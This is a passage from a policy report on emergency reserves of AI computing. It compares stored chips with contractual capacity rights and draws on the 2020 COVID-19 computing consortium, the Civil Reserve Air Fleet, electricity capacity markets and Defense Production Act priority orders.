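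A fall in rents can reduce a chip's resale value by a larger percentage. A chip that rents for $4 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run earns its owner $3. If the rent falls by 35 percent to $2.60, the owner earns $1.60, or 47 percent less. A government that bought a reserve at the prices of autumn 2026 would bear that loss.

### How much an emergency has to be worth

Storing a chip is worthwhile only if the expected yearly saving exceeds the yearly holding cost. If the yearly chance of an emergency is *p* and the chip saves *S* dollars each time, the expected saving is *p* × *S* a year, so *S* must be greater than the holding cost divided by *p*. With a holding cost of $14,000 a year and a 5 percent chance, or one emergency every 20 years on average, each chip must save more than $280,000 per emergency, which is seven times its purchase price. If the chance is only 1 percent, it must save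 more than $1.4 million.

The next table repeats the calculation with recent prices and the measured rates of loss from *DumpsterCluster*. It leaves out storage costs and assumes 5 percent interest and a 5 percent chance of an emergency. A server with eight B200s costs about $600,000, and the table uses one-eighth of that as the price of a single B200.

| Chip | Price | Yearly loss of value | Holding cost per year | Saving needed per emergency |
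|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | $40,000 | 30% | $14,000 | $280,000 |
| H100, cheapest | $25,000 | 27% | $8,000 | $160,000 |
| H100, most expensive | $40,000 | 27% | $12,800 | $256,000 |
| B200 with server | $75,000 | 27% | $24,000 | $480,000 |
| B200 with server, ageing like a V100 | $75,000 | 48% | $39,750 | $795,000 |

The saving only includes harm that the government could not have prevented more cheaply. If an emergency lasts 90 days and the chip runs the whole time, the chip must be worth about $130 an hour to save $280,000. That is 18 times the price of renting a B300 in late November. If the government could still rent chips at ten times the normal price, paying that would be better than storing them for years. In a year-long blockade, the chip would need to be worth only $32 an hour.

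Storing chips therefore makes most sense for long interruptions and for users who would suffer badly without a few particular machines. A hospital network might easily lose more than $280,000 for each missing chip if it could no longer read emergency scans. A company that has to delay training a new model can usually recover its losses later, so the public has less reason to insure it.

### What the US government has bought

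The White House requested $9 billion for the intelligence agencies, which lacked both the latest AI chips and data centres that could run them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the agencies could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. Those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which required more power and liquid cooling than the agencies' data centres had. The agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years to upgrade the data centres.

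The government could buy at most 120,000 GPUs if it spent the whole $9 billion on servers at the B200 price above, but it will get fewer because part of the money is for the facilities. Even with immediate approval, the agencies would wait a long time, because classified data centres are physically separate from commercial ones and companies can't convert ordinary sites quickly. The administration moved $800 million from other programmes to get some capacity sooner.

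The rest needs approval from Congress, and the public can't easily tell whether Congress has given it. In July the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed a bill that would significantly increase funding for the agencies' use of advanced AI models. Bills like this authorise spending, but a separate appropriations law must provide the money. The Senate's version puts the amounts in a classified schedule, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The defence spending bill, which normally carries much of the intelligence budget, was still a committee draft in mid-November (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

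The agencies want these chips for everyday work such as searching intercepted communications, so buying them is ordinary procurement. Los Alamos's Venado is a better model for a reserve, although the laboratory did not build it as one. It has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips and began operating in 2024, before OpenAI released the o3 model that researchers later ran on it. At the example's holding cost, keeping the same number of chips unused in a warehouse would have cost about $36 million a year. Lehane wants such capacity to be "refreshable", so the government would have to keep paying for new chips.

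### Chinese stockpiles before export controls

Chinese companies have more experience of stockpiling AI chips than any government, because they have repeatedly bought ahead of American export controls. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for 100,000 A800s to be delivered that year, and the other $4 billion was for chips to be delivered in 2024. The A800 was a version of the A100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first controls. In October 2023 the United States extended the controls to the A800, which blocked the 2024 deliveries.

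The chips that did arrive were valuable. In November 2023 Tencent's president said the company had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations. In December 2024 DeepSeek released its V3 model, which it had trained on 2,048 H800 chips. The United States had barred sales of the H800 to China 14 months earlier.

In 2024 Huawei and other Chinese companies also bought large amounts of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung before American export controls took effect that December. Industry analysts estimated that Huawei had accumulated about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C accelerators, which use eight each. They expected the supply to run out around the end of 2025. This stock became outdated more slowly than an American one would have, because Huawei could design its accelerators around the memory it had, and the controls also kept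 newer memory from its competitors in China.

It is hard to know how much these stocks helped, because Chinese companies also had other sources of chips. They rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, and smugglers brought some into the country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Legal sales also resumed for a time. Observer reported that Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion worth of Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended in late October 2026, but that the company assumes no such sales in its forecast for the next quarter.

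Export controls also changed the cost of holding chips. SMM reported in September 2026 that Chinese prices for the A100 and A800 were rising, although both would normally have been nearly obsolete by then. One seller wanted 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server that could earn at most 85,000 yuan a month in rent, so a buyer would need at least 40 months to recover the price. SMM warns that one quote is weak evidence about the market, but the price suggests that the seller expected old chips to stay useful for years. For a company that correctly expects an embargo, the holding cost can be much lower than the formula gives, or even negative.

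### Keeping reserve chips in daily use

The Chinese companies used most of these chips to train and run models, so the chips earned money while they lost value. A government could likewise let researchers or paying customers use its reserve, then take it back in an emergency.

Keeping reserve chips in use is much cheaper than storing them. An H100 that rents for $2.74 an hour and is busy 70 percent of the time brings in about $16,800 a year. That covers the $14,000 holding cost in the example and leaves about $2,800 for power, space and staff. A government that gave the time to researchers would receive no rent, but the research would have some value.

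The main cost arises when the government displaces the chips' users. In a 90-day emergency, those users would lose up to 2,160 hours on each chip. If that time were worth five times its normal rent to them, the loss would be about $30,000 per chip. With a 5 percent chance of an emergency each year, the expected cost is about $1,500 per chip each year, roughly a tenth of the cost of storing the chip. The machines would also be available within hours, since staff would already have installed and tested them.

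These savings depend on having work that can be paused. A training run can save its progress and continue later, but a hospital service can't shut down for 90 days. If important services gradually move onto the reserve because its machines are reliable and cheap, officials will find it hard to remove them. The government could prevent this by admitting only interruptible work and practising a takeover every year.

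Chips reserved for classified work are harder to keep busy, because intelligence agencies can't rent space on their secure networks to outside companies. The agencies would need enough low-priority work of their own to fill the idle time. They could also arrange for commercial capacity, but it would help only with tasks they can safely do outside those networks.

A reserve in daily use also can't replace many broken machines during a blockade, because its chips are already installed and wear out along with everyone else's. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the GPUs and their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had required a new chip, about 9 percent of the chips would have to be replaced each year. At that rate, critical services that used 1,000 accelerators would need about 90 spares for a year-long blockade, and holding them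 would cost about $1.3 million a year. The spares would have to fit the servers those services already use, which may mean storing an older model of chip.

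## Reserving computing capacity instead of hardware

In March 2020 the United States put together a makeshift capacity reserve in about a week. The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium gave researchers free computing time on supercomputers and commercial clouds that normally did other work. Members joined voluntarily, and nobody else had a legal right to use their machines. The government later drew up a plan for a permanent reserve but does not appear to have carried it out.

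### The consortium of 2020

IBM proposed the idea to the White House on March 17, and President Trump announced the consortium five days later. The founders included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy, which then ran the world's two most powerful supercomputers. Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022), who helped to run the consortium, explain in *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* that there was no time for contracts, so each member agreed to a short statement of intent to provide machines and staff for free and at its own risk.

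The first members of the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium offered more than 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). Japan's Fugaku, which had just become the world's fastest supercomputer, joined within a few months (Nextgov, *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, 2020). The consortium eventually had 43 members, more than 600 petaflops and over 50,000 GPUs. That was a very large amount of computing power for science at the time, but about 9,000 H100 GPUs would match those petaflops on the high-precision measure used to rank supercomputers.

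Researchers applied through a website that the NSF already used to allocate supercomputer time. A panel of scientists judged each proposal by its likely benefit, its technical feasibility, the team's experience, and how much computing it needed. A second panel, which included the machines' owners, then matched approved projects to machines. Researchers could ask for a system they already knew. The host institution then had to open an account for them, which usually took a day or two. The first proposal arrived on March 24, and the first project started on March 26.

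By late 2021 the consortium had supported more than 115 projects. A team at the University of Tennessee identified three approved drugs that made live coronavirus less infectious in experiments. Engineers at Duke University simulated how several patients could share one ventilator and applied for emergency approval of their method. But Brase and colleagues call the direct effect on the pandemic mixed. Projects on patient care, which could have helped soonest, were less successful, partly because the teams had little experience with supercomputers and had trouble getting patient data. The lack of contracts also limited the consortium to publishable research, which probably excluded useful projects at drug companies.

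The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), the US government's plan for a permanent successor to the consortium, acknowledges that the consortium delayed other research projects and greatly increased the workload of the staff involved. The size of the delay is unknown because the members had no shared system for recording who used which machine and for how long.

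### The plan for a permanent reserve

Under the 2021 plan, government laboratories, universities and companies would agree in advance to provide computing capacity in a crisis. A small program office would run the reserve and write the criteria for activating and deactivating it. The office could also request activation in an unforeseen crisis. A separate federal body would have to approve the office's rules. At least once a year, the office would hold an exercise to test the software and introduce computer specialists to the people who would need them, such as epidemiologists and hurricane forecasters.

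The plan compensates public laboratories by buying them extra capacity. Suppose a laboratory intends to buy a machine with 10,000 chips, and the government pays for another 2,000. In normal years the laboratory uses all 12,000 for its own research, so the extra chips never sit idle. If it has to hand over 6,000 in an emergency, it still has 6,000 left, compared with 4,000 if it had bought the smaller machine. This reduces the kind of delay to other research that the consortium caused.

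The office would cost an estimated $2 million a year, and the software to connect the different machines another $2 million. The extra capacity would cost much more, which the plan estimates at 20 percent of an agency's annual spending on computing resources. For fiscal 2026, the president requested $1.43 billion for high-end computing infrastructure and applications across all agencies, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). A fifth of that is $286 million, but the true figure would be lower because the budget line includes software.

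The same request would have cut the NSF's part of this budget from about $207 million to $40 million. Congress does not have to follow the president's request, but a reserve that relies on public research machines shrinks if the government stops buying them.

### The exercise of 2024 and the missing legal authority

On August 21, 2024, the office that coordinates federal computing research sponsored a tabletop exercise, a structured discussion of an imaginary crisis, with a pilot office for the reserve. Twenty experts, mostly from federal agencies and national laboratories, discussed a large leak of liquefied natural gas in the Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier in Washington State, one week and then six months after the eruption began. Nobody moved any computing work, so the exercise could not show how quickly the machines would become available.

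Participants in a tabletop exercise thought that agencies could solve the technical problems of sharing computers fairly quickly, but they worried more about legal authority. According to *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024), an agency may need months to get permission to share its machines or data with another, and sometimes needs a new law or an order from the president. Some agencies must publish their data while others must keep theirs private, so even two willing agencies may be unable to work together. These obstacles mattered less in 2020, when volunteers shared machines for open research.

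The experts also could not say what the reserve was for. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had more than a dozen emergencies open at the time, far too many to interrupt research for each one, but a reserve kept only for another pandemic would hardly ever be used. The experts were also unsure whether the reserve should help emergency managers directly, for example by planning evacuation routes, or only support research. This choice affects the hardware and contracts, because an evacuation model may need a few machines within an hour, while a research team can wait several days for thousands.

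In March 2025 the pilot's backers held a workshop near Washington on using computers to support high-stakes decisions. *Enhancing national security and resilience through computational decision support* (Parashar, Arthur and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop, which partly aimed to find tools that the reserve could use. According to the University of Utah's SCI Institute, the organisers left data-sharing agreements out of the discussion, even though the exercise had just identified such agreements as a serious obstacle.

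That workshop is the latest activity listed by NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research and hosts the pilot office. The office may still exist, but there is little evidence that it has signed up any machines.

In October 2026, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in computing credits and software tools to the government's Genesis Mission for everyday science, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. If the full amount went to computing at $3 per chip-hour, it would pay for 800 million hours, or about 91,000 chips for a year. These contributions are voluntary and meant for research, but the government could ask for an emergency right in similar deals, since companies that donate computing for science may also be willing to reserve some for a crisis.

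### How the Civil Reserve Air Fleet works

The 2021 plan compares its reserve to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which American airlines promise planes to the military. The US government set it up in 1951, after the Berlin airlift showed how many aircraft a crisis could require. The scheme lets the armed forces plan for a large war without buying hundreds of transport planes they would rarely use.

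An airline first signs a contract that commits particular aircraft, with at least four crews for each. The crews can't include pilots whom the military would call up as reservists, because those pilots would be unavailable when the planes were needed. Military inspectors check the airline's safety and operations. The airline then continues to fly the planes for its own customers.

In return, the airline can compete for the government's peacetime business, such as flying troops and military cargo. Airlines earn points for the aircraft they commit, and more points entitle them to more of this business. An airline that doesn't want to fly military charters can let a partner use its points for a commission.

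The military can activate the fleet in three stages. Stage I is for a regional crisis, Stage II for a major war and Stage III for national mobilisation, and each stage makes more aircraft available. The head of US Transportation Command decides whether to activate a stage, with the defence secretary's approval. Airlines must have a plane ready within 24 to 48 hours of receiving a mission. They supply the crews and maintenance, and the military decides where the planes go. The government pays rates set in advance and can insure the planes if commercial insurers refuse to cover flights into a war zone.

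The first activation came in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and moved from Stage I to Stage II in January 1991. Civilian planes carried roughly two-thirds of the troops and a quarter of the air cargo for the war. The military used Stage I again in 2003 for the Iraq war and in August 2021 to help evacuate people from Afghanistan. For the evacuation, it needed only 18 planes, which carried evacuees onward from bases outside the country while military aircraft flew in and out of Kabul.

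The Gulf War also revealed a weakness in the incentives. Airlines that had sent planes to the military worried that their displaced customers would stay with competitors. The government later offered participating airlines more peacetime business, including flying federal employees on official trips. A cloud company would have the same worry, since a customer who loses machines for two months may switch providers permanently.

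Peacetime business may also be a weaker incentive for cloud companies than for airlines. Military charters are valuable to an airline with empty planes, but a cloud company that has sold all its AI chip capacity for the next two years doesn't need a government contract. Such contracts would become more attractive if the surplus of late 2026 lasted.

### Carroll's proposal for military computing

In *The US military needs a commercial backup plan*, Carroll (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI chips. She is a major in the US Space Force and a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She worries that conditions in a war could change so quickly that the military would have to retrain its AI models, which can take thousands of GPUs. Classified work currently has to run in separate, government-controlled data centres, which may have too few chips for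 a sudden increase in demand.

Carroll considers it a mistake to fill those data centres with spare chips. The chips would sit idle between crises at great expense, take supply from commercial buyers, and might still be too few in a conflict with China. Companies invested an estimated $320 billion in AI hardware in 2025, and she wants the military to sign contracts in advance that would let it run classified work on some of this hardware under defined emergency conditions. Software would control access to the data and ensure that none remained afterwards.

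Reserving capacity in commercial data centres raises security concerns, because they may employ foreign nationals and have weaker physical protection than a military base. Carroll accepts that software controls are imperfect, but argues that the risk may be worth taking if it means retraining an important model in days instead of weeks. Her main evidence is that Google Cloud already protects sensitive government data with such controls. However, that data is unclassified, so a foreign intelligence service has less reason to spend years trying to break in.

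Many newer chips support confidential computing, which isolates or encrypts data during processing so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. This makes Carroll's idea more plausible, but the technique is vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack of this kind, which they called TEE.fail, that could extract secret keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. A government that borrowed a commercial data centre would therefore still need to control who could enter the building, and it would have to vet the staff before the crisis.

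A leak also outlasts the emergency. When an airline gets its plane back, the military loses little, but a country can't take back a secret targeting model once an enemy has copied it. Carroll's trade-off is easiest to accept for models whose value expires quickly, such as one trained to recognise this week's enemy decoys, and much harder to accept for intelligence that could identify a human source.

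None of this affects civilian uses such as drug discovery, flood forecasting or repairing water utilities' software. Most of that work could run in an ordinary commercial data centre with good security, so a government could start with civilian uses while researchers work on the classified case.

### Trading Army land for computing

A private data centre on a military base would solve part of the security problem, because the military already controls who can enter. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Defense to lease land to private data centre developers. In March 2026 the Carlyle Group, an investment firm, and the data centre company CyrusOne won the right to develop large sites on federally owned land in Texas and Utah, according to Mother Jones. US law lets the armed forces accept payment in kind for land, so the Army can take some of the rent as computing instead of cash.

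The rent alone would not buy much computing capacity. If it is worth $5 million a year and the developer charges the Army $3 per chip-hour, the Army could use about 190 chips all year, in a data centre that might contain tens of thousands. The Army would get far more protection by using the rent to buy a right to take over machines in an emergency. It would have to negotiate that right before signing, because the developer needs to tell its customers that they may lose access.

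The leases are also controversial. The proposed Texas site could use more electricity than the whole city of El Paso, and the Department of Defense has not explained where the power will come from. Representative Rashida Tlaib proposed an amendment to a defence spending bill that would have banned AI data centres on federal land. The Republicans in charge of the bill rejected it, and she later introduced the ban as a separate bill. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill would ban Chinese-built components in data centres on military bases. The Army objected that this ban was unworkable and would drive away more than $1.3 billion in private investment. The origin of the components is still a reasonable concern for a reserve meant for a conflict with China.

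### How a provider would hand over its machines

Cloud companies already sell computing capacity that they can take back. Amazon offers spare machines at a large discount on condition that it can reclaim them with two minutes' notice, and Google gives 30 seconds. A capacity reserve could use the same type of contract with longer notice. The customer would pay less in normal times, and the provider could interrupt the customer's work when the government activated the reserve.

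Training an AI model suits this well because the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to continue later. With a common training method, a checkpoint for a model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) takes up about 5.6 terabytes. Storage accepting 100 gigabytes a second would save it in about a minute. If the provider gives enough notice to save a checkpoint, the customer loses almost no finished work. If the machines stop without warning and the last checkpoint is half an hour old, a run on 10,000 chips loses 5,000 chip-hours, worth $15,000 at $3 per chip-hour.

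Running finished models for users is harder to interrupt. A chatbot or a hospital's diagnostic system has to answer immediately, so its owner would need to move the traffic to another data centre or accept slower service. But providers can pause less urgent jobs and keep the rest running. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, the company Emerald AI slowed or paused flexible jobs on a cluster of 256 GPUs and cut its power use by 25 percent for three hours, while more urgent jobs continued. The test was meant to help the electricity grid, but the software for sorting jobs by urgency would be just as useful for freeing computing capacity in an emergency.

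Many machines are also on long-term leases. If a cloud company has leased a whole data centre to an AI developer for five years, it has no right to promise the same chips to the government unless the lease allows interruptions. Without such a clause, the government would have to sign a contract with the developer instead of, or in addition to, the cloud company.

Once the machines are free, the provider has to erase the previous customer's data from their memory and disks, load the emergency software, and connect the new users. Much of this depends on preparation:

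- The government can store its software and data at the site. Copying 100 terabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 22 hours.
- Users need accounts and security approvals in advance. Brase and colleagues say that existing authorisations would have helped the consortium in 2020.
- The emergency software must already work on the provider's type of chip. A program written for Nvidia GPUs may need considerable changes before it runs well on Google's TPUs.

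Giving the machines back also takes planning. The experts in the 2024 exercise preferred returning them gradually, and some suggested telling every project at the start that its access would be temporary. Without a clear end date, a research team has an incentive to argue that its work is still urgent while the displaced customers keep waiting.

### Lessons from standby electricity payments

Power plants and large batteries are paid to be available on the few days when electricity demand nearly exceeds supply. In Britain's Capacity Market, for example, companies bid in auctions up to four years ahead, and the winners receive a regular payment for each kilowatt they promise. Electricity suppliers cover the cost and pass it on to their customers. Providers get at least four hours' warning of a possible shortage and pay a penalty if they then deliver less than they promised.

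The penalty for each megawatt-hour a plant fails to deliver is one twenty-fourth of the yearly payment for a megawatt. Suppose a plant has promised 10 megawatts at £60 per kilowatt a year, or £600,000 a year in total. If it delivers nothing during a four-hour shortage, it owes about £100,000. Its penalties cannot exceed twice its monthly payment in any month, or its full annual payment in any year.

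Providers must also show each winter that their equipment can produce what they promised. For computing, a similar test would require the provider to move real work onto the reserved chips at short notice. Counting the chips would not reveal the failures that matter most, such as an expired password, an incompatible driver or a customer who refuses to give up the chips.

An hour of computing is less standardized than a megawatt of electricity. A thousand chips spread across ten cities may be adequate for checking software for weaknesses but useless for training one large model, which needs the chips close together on a fast network. A contract would therefore have to specify the type of chip, the memory, the network and the location, much as a stock ticket specifies the oil it covers.

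### What a capacity right might cost

Suppose a government wants the right to use a chip for 60 days in an emergency, and expects one every 20 years. The chip normally rents for $3 an hour. The government pays the provider an availability fee of 5 percent of the yearly rental price, plus 1.5 times the normal price for the hours it uses. The cost has two parts:

- The yearly rental price is 8,760 hours × $3, or $26,280. Five percent of that is $1,314.
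- Sixty days are 1,440 hours, which cost $6,480 at $4.50 an hour. With a 5 percent chance each year, the expected cost is $324.

The total is $1,638 per chip-year, compared with $14,000 in the earlier example of a chip kept in storage. A reserve of 10,000 chips would cost $13.1 million in a year without an emergency and another $64.8 million when the government used it.

The price of computing changes the result directly. The table repeats the sum with the rental prices of autumn 2026 and with less favourable assumptions:

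| Case | Price per hour | Availability fee per year | Expected emergency pay per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $3.00 | $1,314 | $324 | $1,638 |
| H100, mid-October | $2.74 | $1,200 | $296 | $1,496 |
| B300, late November | $7.19 | $3,149 | $777 | $3,926 |
| B300 with a 20% fee | $7.19 | $12,597 | $777 | $13,374 |
| Original example, emergency every 5 years | $3.00 | $1,314 | $1,296 | $2,610 |

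The 5 percent fee is the weakest assumption, because no market for this service exists yet. In the original example, the fee could rise to about 52 percent of the yearly rental price before the capacity right cost as much as the idle chip. At 5 percent, the provider receives about $23 for each of the 72 hours a year it expects to give up. A provider with plenty of interruptible work might accept much less, while one that serves banks and hospitals might refuse at any realistic price.

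The sum leaves out several costs. A two-day exercise each year would add $144 per chip at the normal rental price. The government would also have to pay for security checks, stored data, and staff to keep the emergency software up to date. Some providers will also fail to deliver. If the government expects only 70 percent of the promised chips to be available, it has to reserve about 14,300 to get 10,000, and the fee rises to $1,877 per usable chip. Even with the exercise and this allowance for failure, the total would be around $2,400.

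These figures also make the Army's land deals look more useful. Rent of $5 million a year would buy only 190 chips for everyday use, but it would cover the 5 percent fee on about 3,800.

The penalty for breaking the contract needs more thought than the fee. If computing became so scarce in an emergency that other customers offered $30 an hour, a provider could earn $43,200 from a chip over 60 days by breaking its contract, compared with $6,480 from the government. If the penalty could not exceed the yearly fee, as in the British electricity market, the provider would pay $1,314 to earn an extra $36,720. To prevent this, the government would need a much larger penalty or a court order forcing delivery, and it might have to fall back on compulsory powers. Providers would ask for a higher fee if penalties were higher, so the low cost estimate depends partly on weak enforcement.

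### When an emergency affects the whole reserve

Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers, warned the planners of the US reserve in 2021 that a crisis could also disrupt the machines they were counting on. In 2026, drone strikes on Amazon's data centres disabled two of the company's three zones in the Emirates. A contractual right to use machines in those two zones would have been worthless after the strikes.

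Spreading the reserve over more regions reduces the number of spare chips needed to protect against a local disaster. If a government needs 10,000 chips to remain available after the loss of any one site, it must reserve 20,000 across two equal sites, 15,000 across three, or 12,500 across five. With five sites, the extra chips raise the fee in the original example by a quarter, to about $1,640, which is a modest price for that protection.

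Distance doesn't protect against a shared fault, however. In October 2025 a failure in Amazon's Virginia region disrupted services in many other places that depended on systems there. Two sites may also share a power grid, a network supplier or a vulnerable login system. A reserve that uses several companies would be safer from such faults, although the government would have to prepare its software for each one.

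Standby capacity can fail badly when one event affects many providers, as the electricity industry has seen. During a severe winter storm in December 2022, nearly a quarter of the generating capacity was unavailable in PJM, the largest American grid, which runs from New Jersey to Illinois. Cold weather stopped gas plants and interrupted their fuel supply just as households needed more heat. PJM charged the plants about $1.8 billion in penalties, which it later reduced in a settlement. It has since changed its rules to give less credit to plants that tend to fail at the same time as others. A computing reserve could likewise give ten sites on one cloud platform much less credit than ten independent sites.

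An emergency can also raise demand for machines without damaging any. In a chip shortage like that of 2026, the government would find little unused capacity to take. A capacity right would still work if the government needed only a small part of the total. Taking 10,000 chips from a provider with 200,000 would inconvenience its customers, but most would keep their machines.

Reserving capacity becomes risky when several important users rely on the same chips. A provider could sell emergency rights to a health service, a group of banks and three governments, expecting that they would never all use them at once, but they probably would in a global pandemic or a wave of cyberattacks. Regulators would need a register of these promises, much as the EU requires for emergency oil, and a rule for who gets capacity first.

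The displaced customers may be doing important work too. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from the American Security Project think tank, warns that data centre interruptions can now endanger vital national functions, because government agencies increasingly rely on AI systems hosted there. Before officials clear 10,000 chips for vaccine research, they therefore need to know what is running on them. A provider often can't tell whether a customer's job is a marketing experiment or part of an ambulance service, so customers would have to declare their essential work in advance, and someone would have to check that they didn't label all their work essential.

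Reserved computing capacity could remain available even if a blockade of Taiwan cut off the supply of new chips. If 9 percent of a provider's 100,000 chips failed in a year and it could not replace them, it would still have 91,000, enough to honour a right to use 10,000. A hospital whose own servers broke down could move its scan-reading system to the reserved chips. Systems that must stay in a particular building, such as those on a classified network or in a factory that can't tolerate delays, would still need spare chips in storage.

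Capacity rights are least useful during an attack on the cloud itself. If intruders took control of the software a provider uses to manage its data centres, the government might have a valid claim on thousands of working chips but no safe way to use them. Defenders would need at least a small cluster that runs separately from the commercial platforms, with its own staff, logins and copies of the AI models they use to find and repair the damage.

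## Emergency powers over chips and cloud capacity

A government without a reserve can still get chips or cloud capacity quickly if the law lets it require suppliers to fill its orders first. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. As of early December 2026, the act is in force, but it expires on December 11 unless Congress extends it again.

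The original Act also let the president requisition property and set prices. Congress let those powers lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, so the president can't use the Act to seize a data centre. Of the remaining parts, Titles I and III matter most for AI hardware. Title I lets the government put its own orders first. Title III lets it pay companies to expand supply, for example through loans and purchases, according to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

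### How a rated order moves through the supply chain

The Department of Commerce runs the priority system for most industrial goods and services under the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016). The Federal Register's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) lists later changes, some as minor as a corrected date in an example. An order can be rated DO or DX. DO orders go ahead of unrated orders, and DX orders go ahead of both DO and unrated orders.

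Suppose the Department of Homeland Security orders 1,250 servers with eight AI chips each, to defend water utilities against a wave of cyberattacks. The order carries a DO rating, along with a code for the government programme and a specific delivery date rather than "as soon as possible". The server maker must accept the order if it can meet the date by delaying ordinary customers. If it would still miss the date, it must offer the earliest one it can meet. It then has to place DO-rated orders with its own suppliers for the chips, memory and power supplies, and those companies must do the same with theirs.

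A supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. After a disaster, the order can require an answer within six hours. The supplier can't charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order.

Nvidia has to obey an American rated order, but TSMC's factories in Taiwan do not. TSMC might cooperate anyway to keep a good customer. Even if it refused, Nvidia would have to divert suitable chips that it had in stock or was about to ship to someone else. In a blockade of Taiwan, those might be the only chips the government could get through an order.

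The rules cover services as well as goods, so an agency could place a rated order for cloud capacity. But a company that makes something only for its own use, and has sold none of it for two years, may refuse a rated order for it. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold. So an AI developer that trains models on its own chips and never rents them out could probably refuse, while a cloud company that rents out most of its machines could not. Electricity falls under the Department of Energy, so an agency that needed both machines and extra power for them would have to deal with two departments.

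### What happens when the factory is fully booked

Take a factory that makes 5,000 AI chips a week and has sold its whole output for the next 12 weeks. The government wants 10,000 chips. Without a rating, it would wait until week 14. With a rated order due at the end of week 4, it takes the production of weeks 3 and 4:

| Customer | Chips | Finished without the rating | Finished with the rating |
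|---|---|---|---|
| Medical equipment maker | 10,000 | Week 2 | Week 2 |
| Government | 10,000 | Week 14 | Week 4 |
| Cloud company | 20,000 | Week 6 | Week 8 |
| University | 10,000 | Week 8 | Week 10 |
| AI developer | 20,000 | Week 12 | Week 14 |

The factory makes 70,000 chips in 14 weeks either way. The government gets 10,000 chips ten weeks earlier and the other customers get 50,000 chips two weeks later, so the government gains the same 100,000 chip-weeks that the others lose. At $3 per chip-hour, the lost time is worth about $50 million, and the government does not pay for it.

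The factory could instead put more of the delay on one customer. If it kept the AI developer on schedule, the university would wait until week 14 and the total loss would be the same. The medical equipment maker avoids a delay only because its order was due first. If it had been due in week 4, the factory could have pushed it back too, because all unrated orders have the same standing.

A rated order adds supply only if it helps someone expand production. A company with special permission can use one to buy manufacturing equipment, which might let a new factory open sooner but does little for an emergency already under way.

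### Allocation orders, hoarding and voluntary agreements

When reprioritizing orders is not enough, Commerce can control how companies distribute a good or service. The eCFR, the government's continuously updated version of the rules, lists three types of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve materials or capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. A directive requires a company to do something, such as divert a facility to another purpose, or to stop doing something. An allotment limits the quantity available for a particular use.

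A set-aside could create a capacity reserve without a contract. Commerce might tell a cloud company with 200,000 chips to keep 10,000 free. If those chips stood idle for a year, the company would lose about $263 million in rent at $3 an hour per chip. In the earlier example of a voluntary contract, the chips stay in use and the availability fee is $13.1 million.

Allocation comes with more safeguards than an ordinary rated order. Commerce may use it only if rated orders would fail to meet defence needs or would severely disrupt the economy for a long time. It must first write a plan that gives the expected start and end dates and assesses the effect on civilian buyers. It also can't make one company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. To control the general distribution of a material among civilians, it needs the president's approval and a finding that the material is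 scarce and essential to national defence.

The Act also bans hoarding, but only of materials that the president has designated. Nobody may accumulate more of these than they reasonably need, or buy them to resell above the prevailing price. In March 2020 the health department designated masks and ventilators, among other goods. A ban on hoarding AI chips would be harder to enforce, because a cloud company can justify almost any purchase by citing its growth plans. A hospital that stores spare accelerators in case of a blockade would also want assurance beforehand that officials consider them a reasonable need.

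Companies can instead agree to divide production or capacity. This would normally risk breaking competition law, so the Act gives them a legal defence if the government sponsors and supervises the agreement. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement for making and distributing medical supplies in a pandemic. A similar agreement for computing could let cloud companies plan which of them would take over a hospital's systems after an attack. They would need to have it in place before the attack, because the required reviews by competition officials take time.

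### Whether the Act is in force

Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act at least 53 times, usually for limited periods, and it lapsed in October and November 2025. The annual defence bill of December 2025 extended it to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). Section 2004 of a temporary funding bill then moved the expiry date to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed that bill on September 2 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

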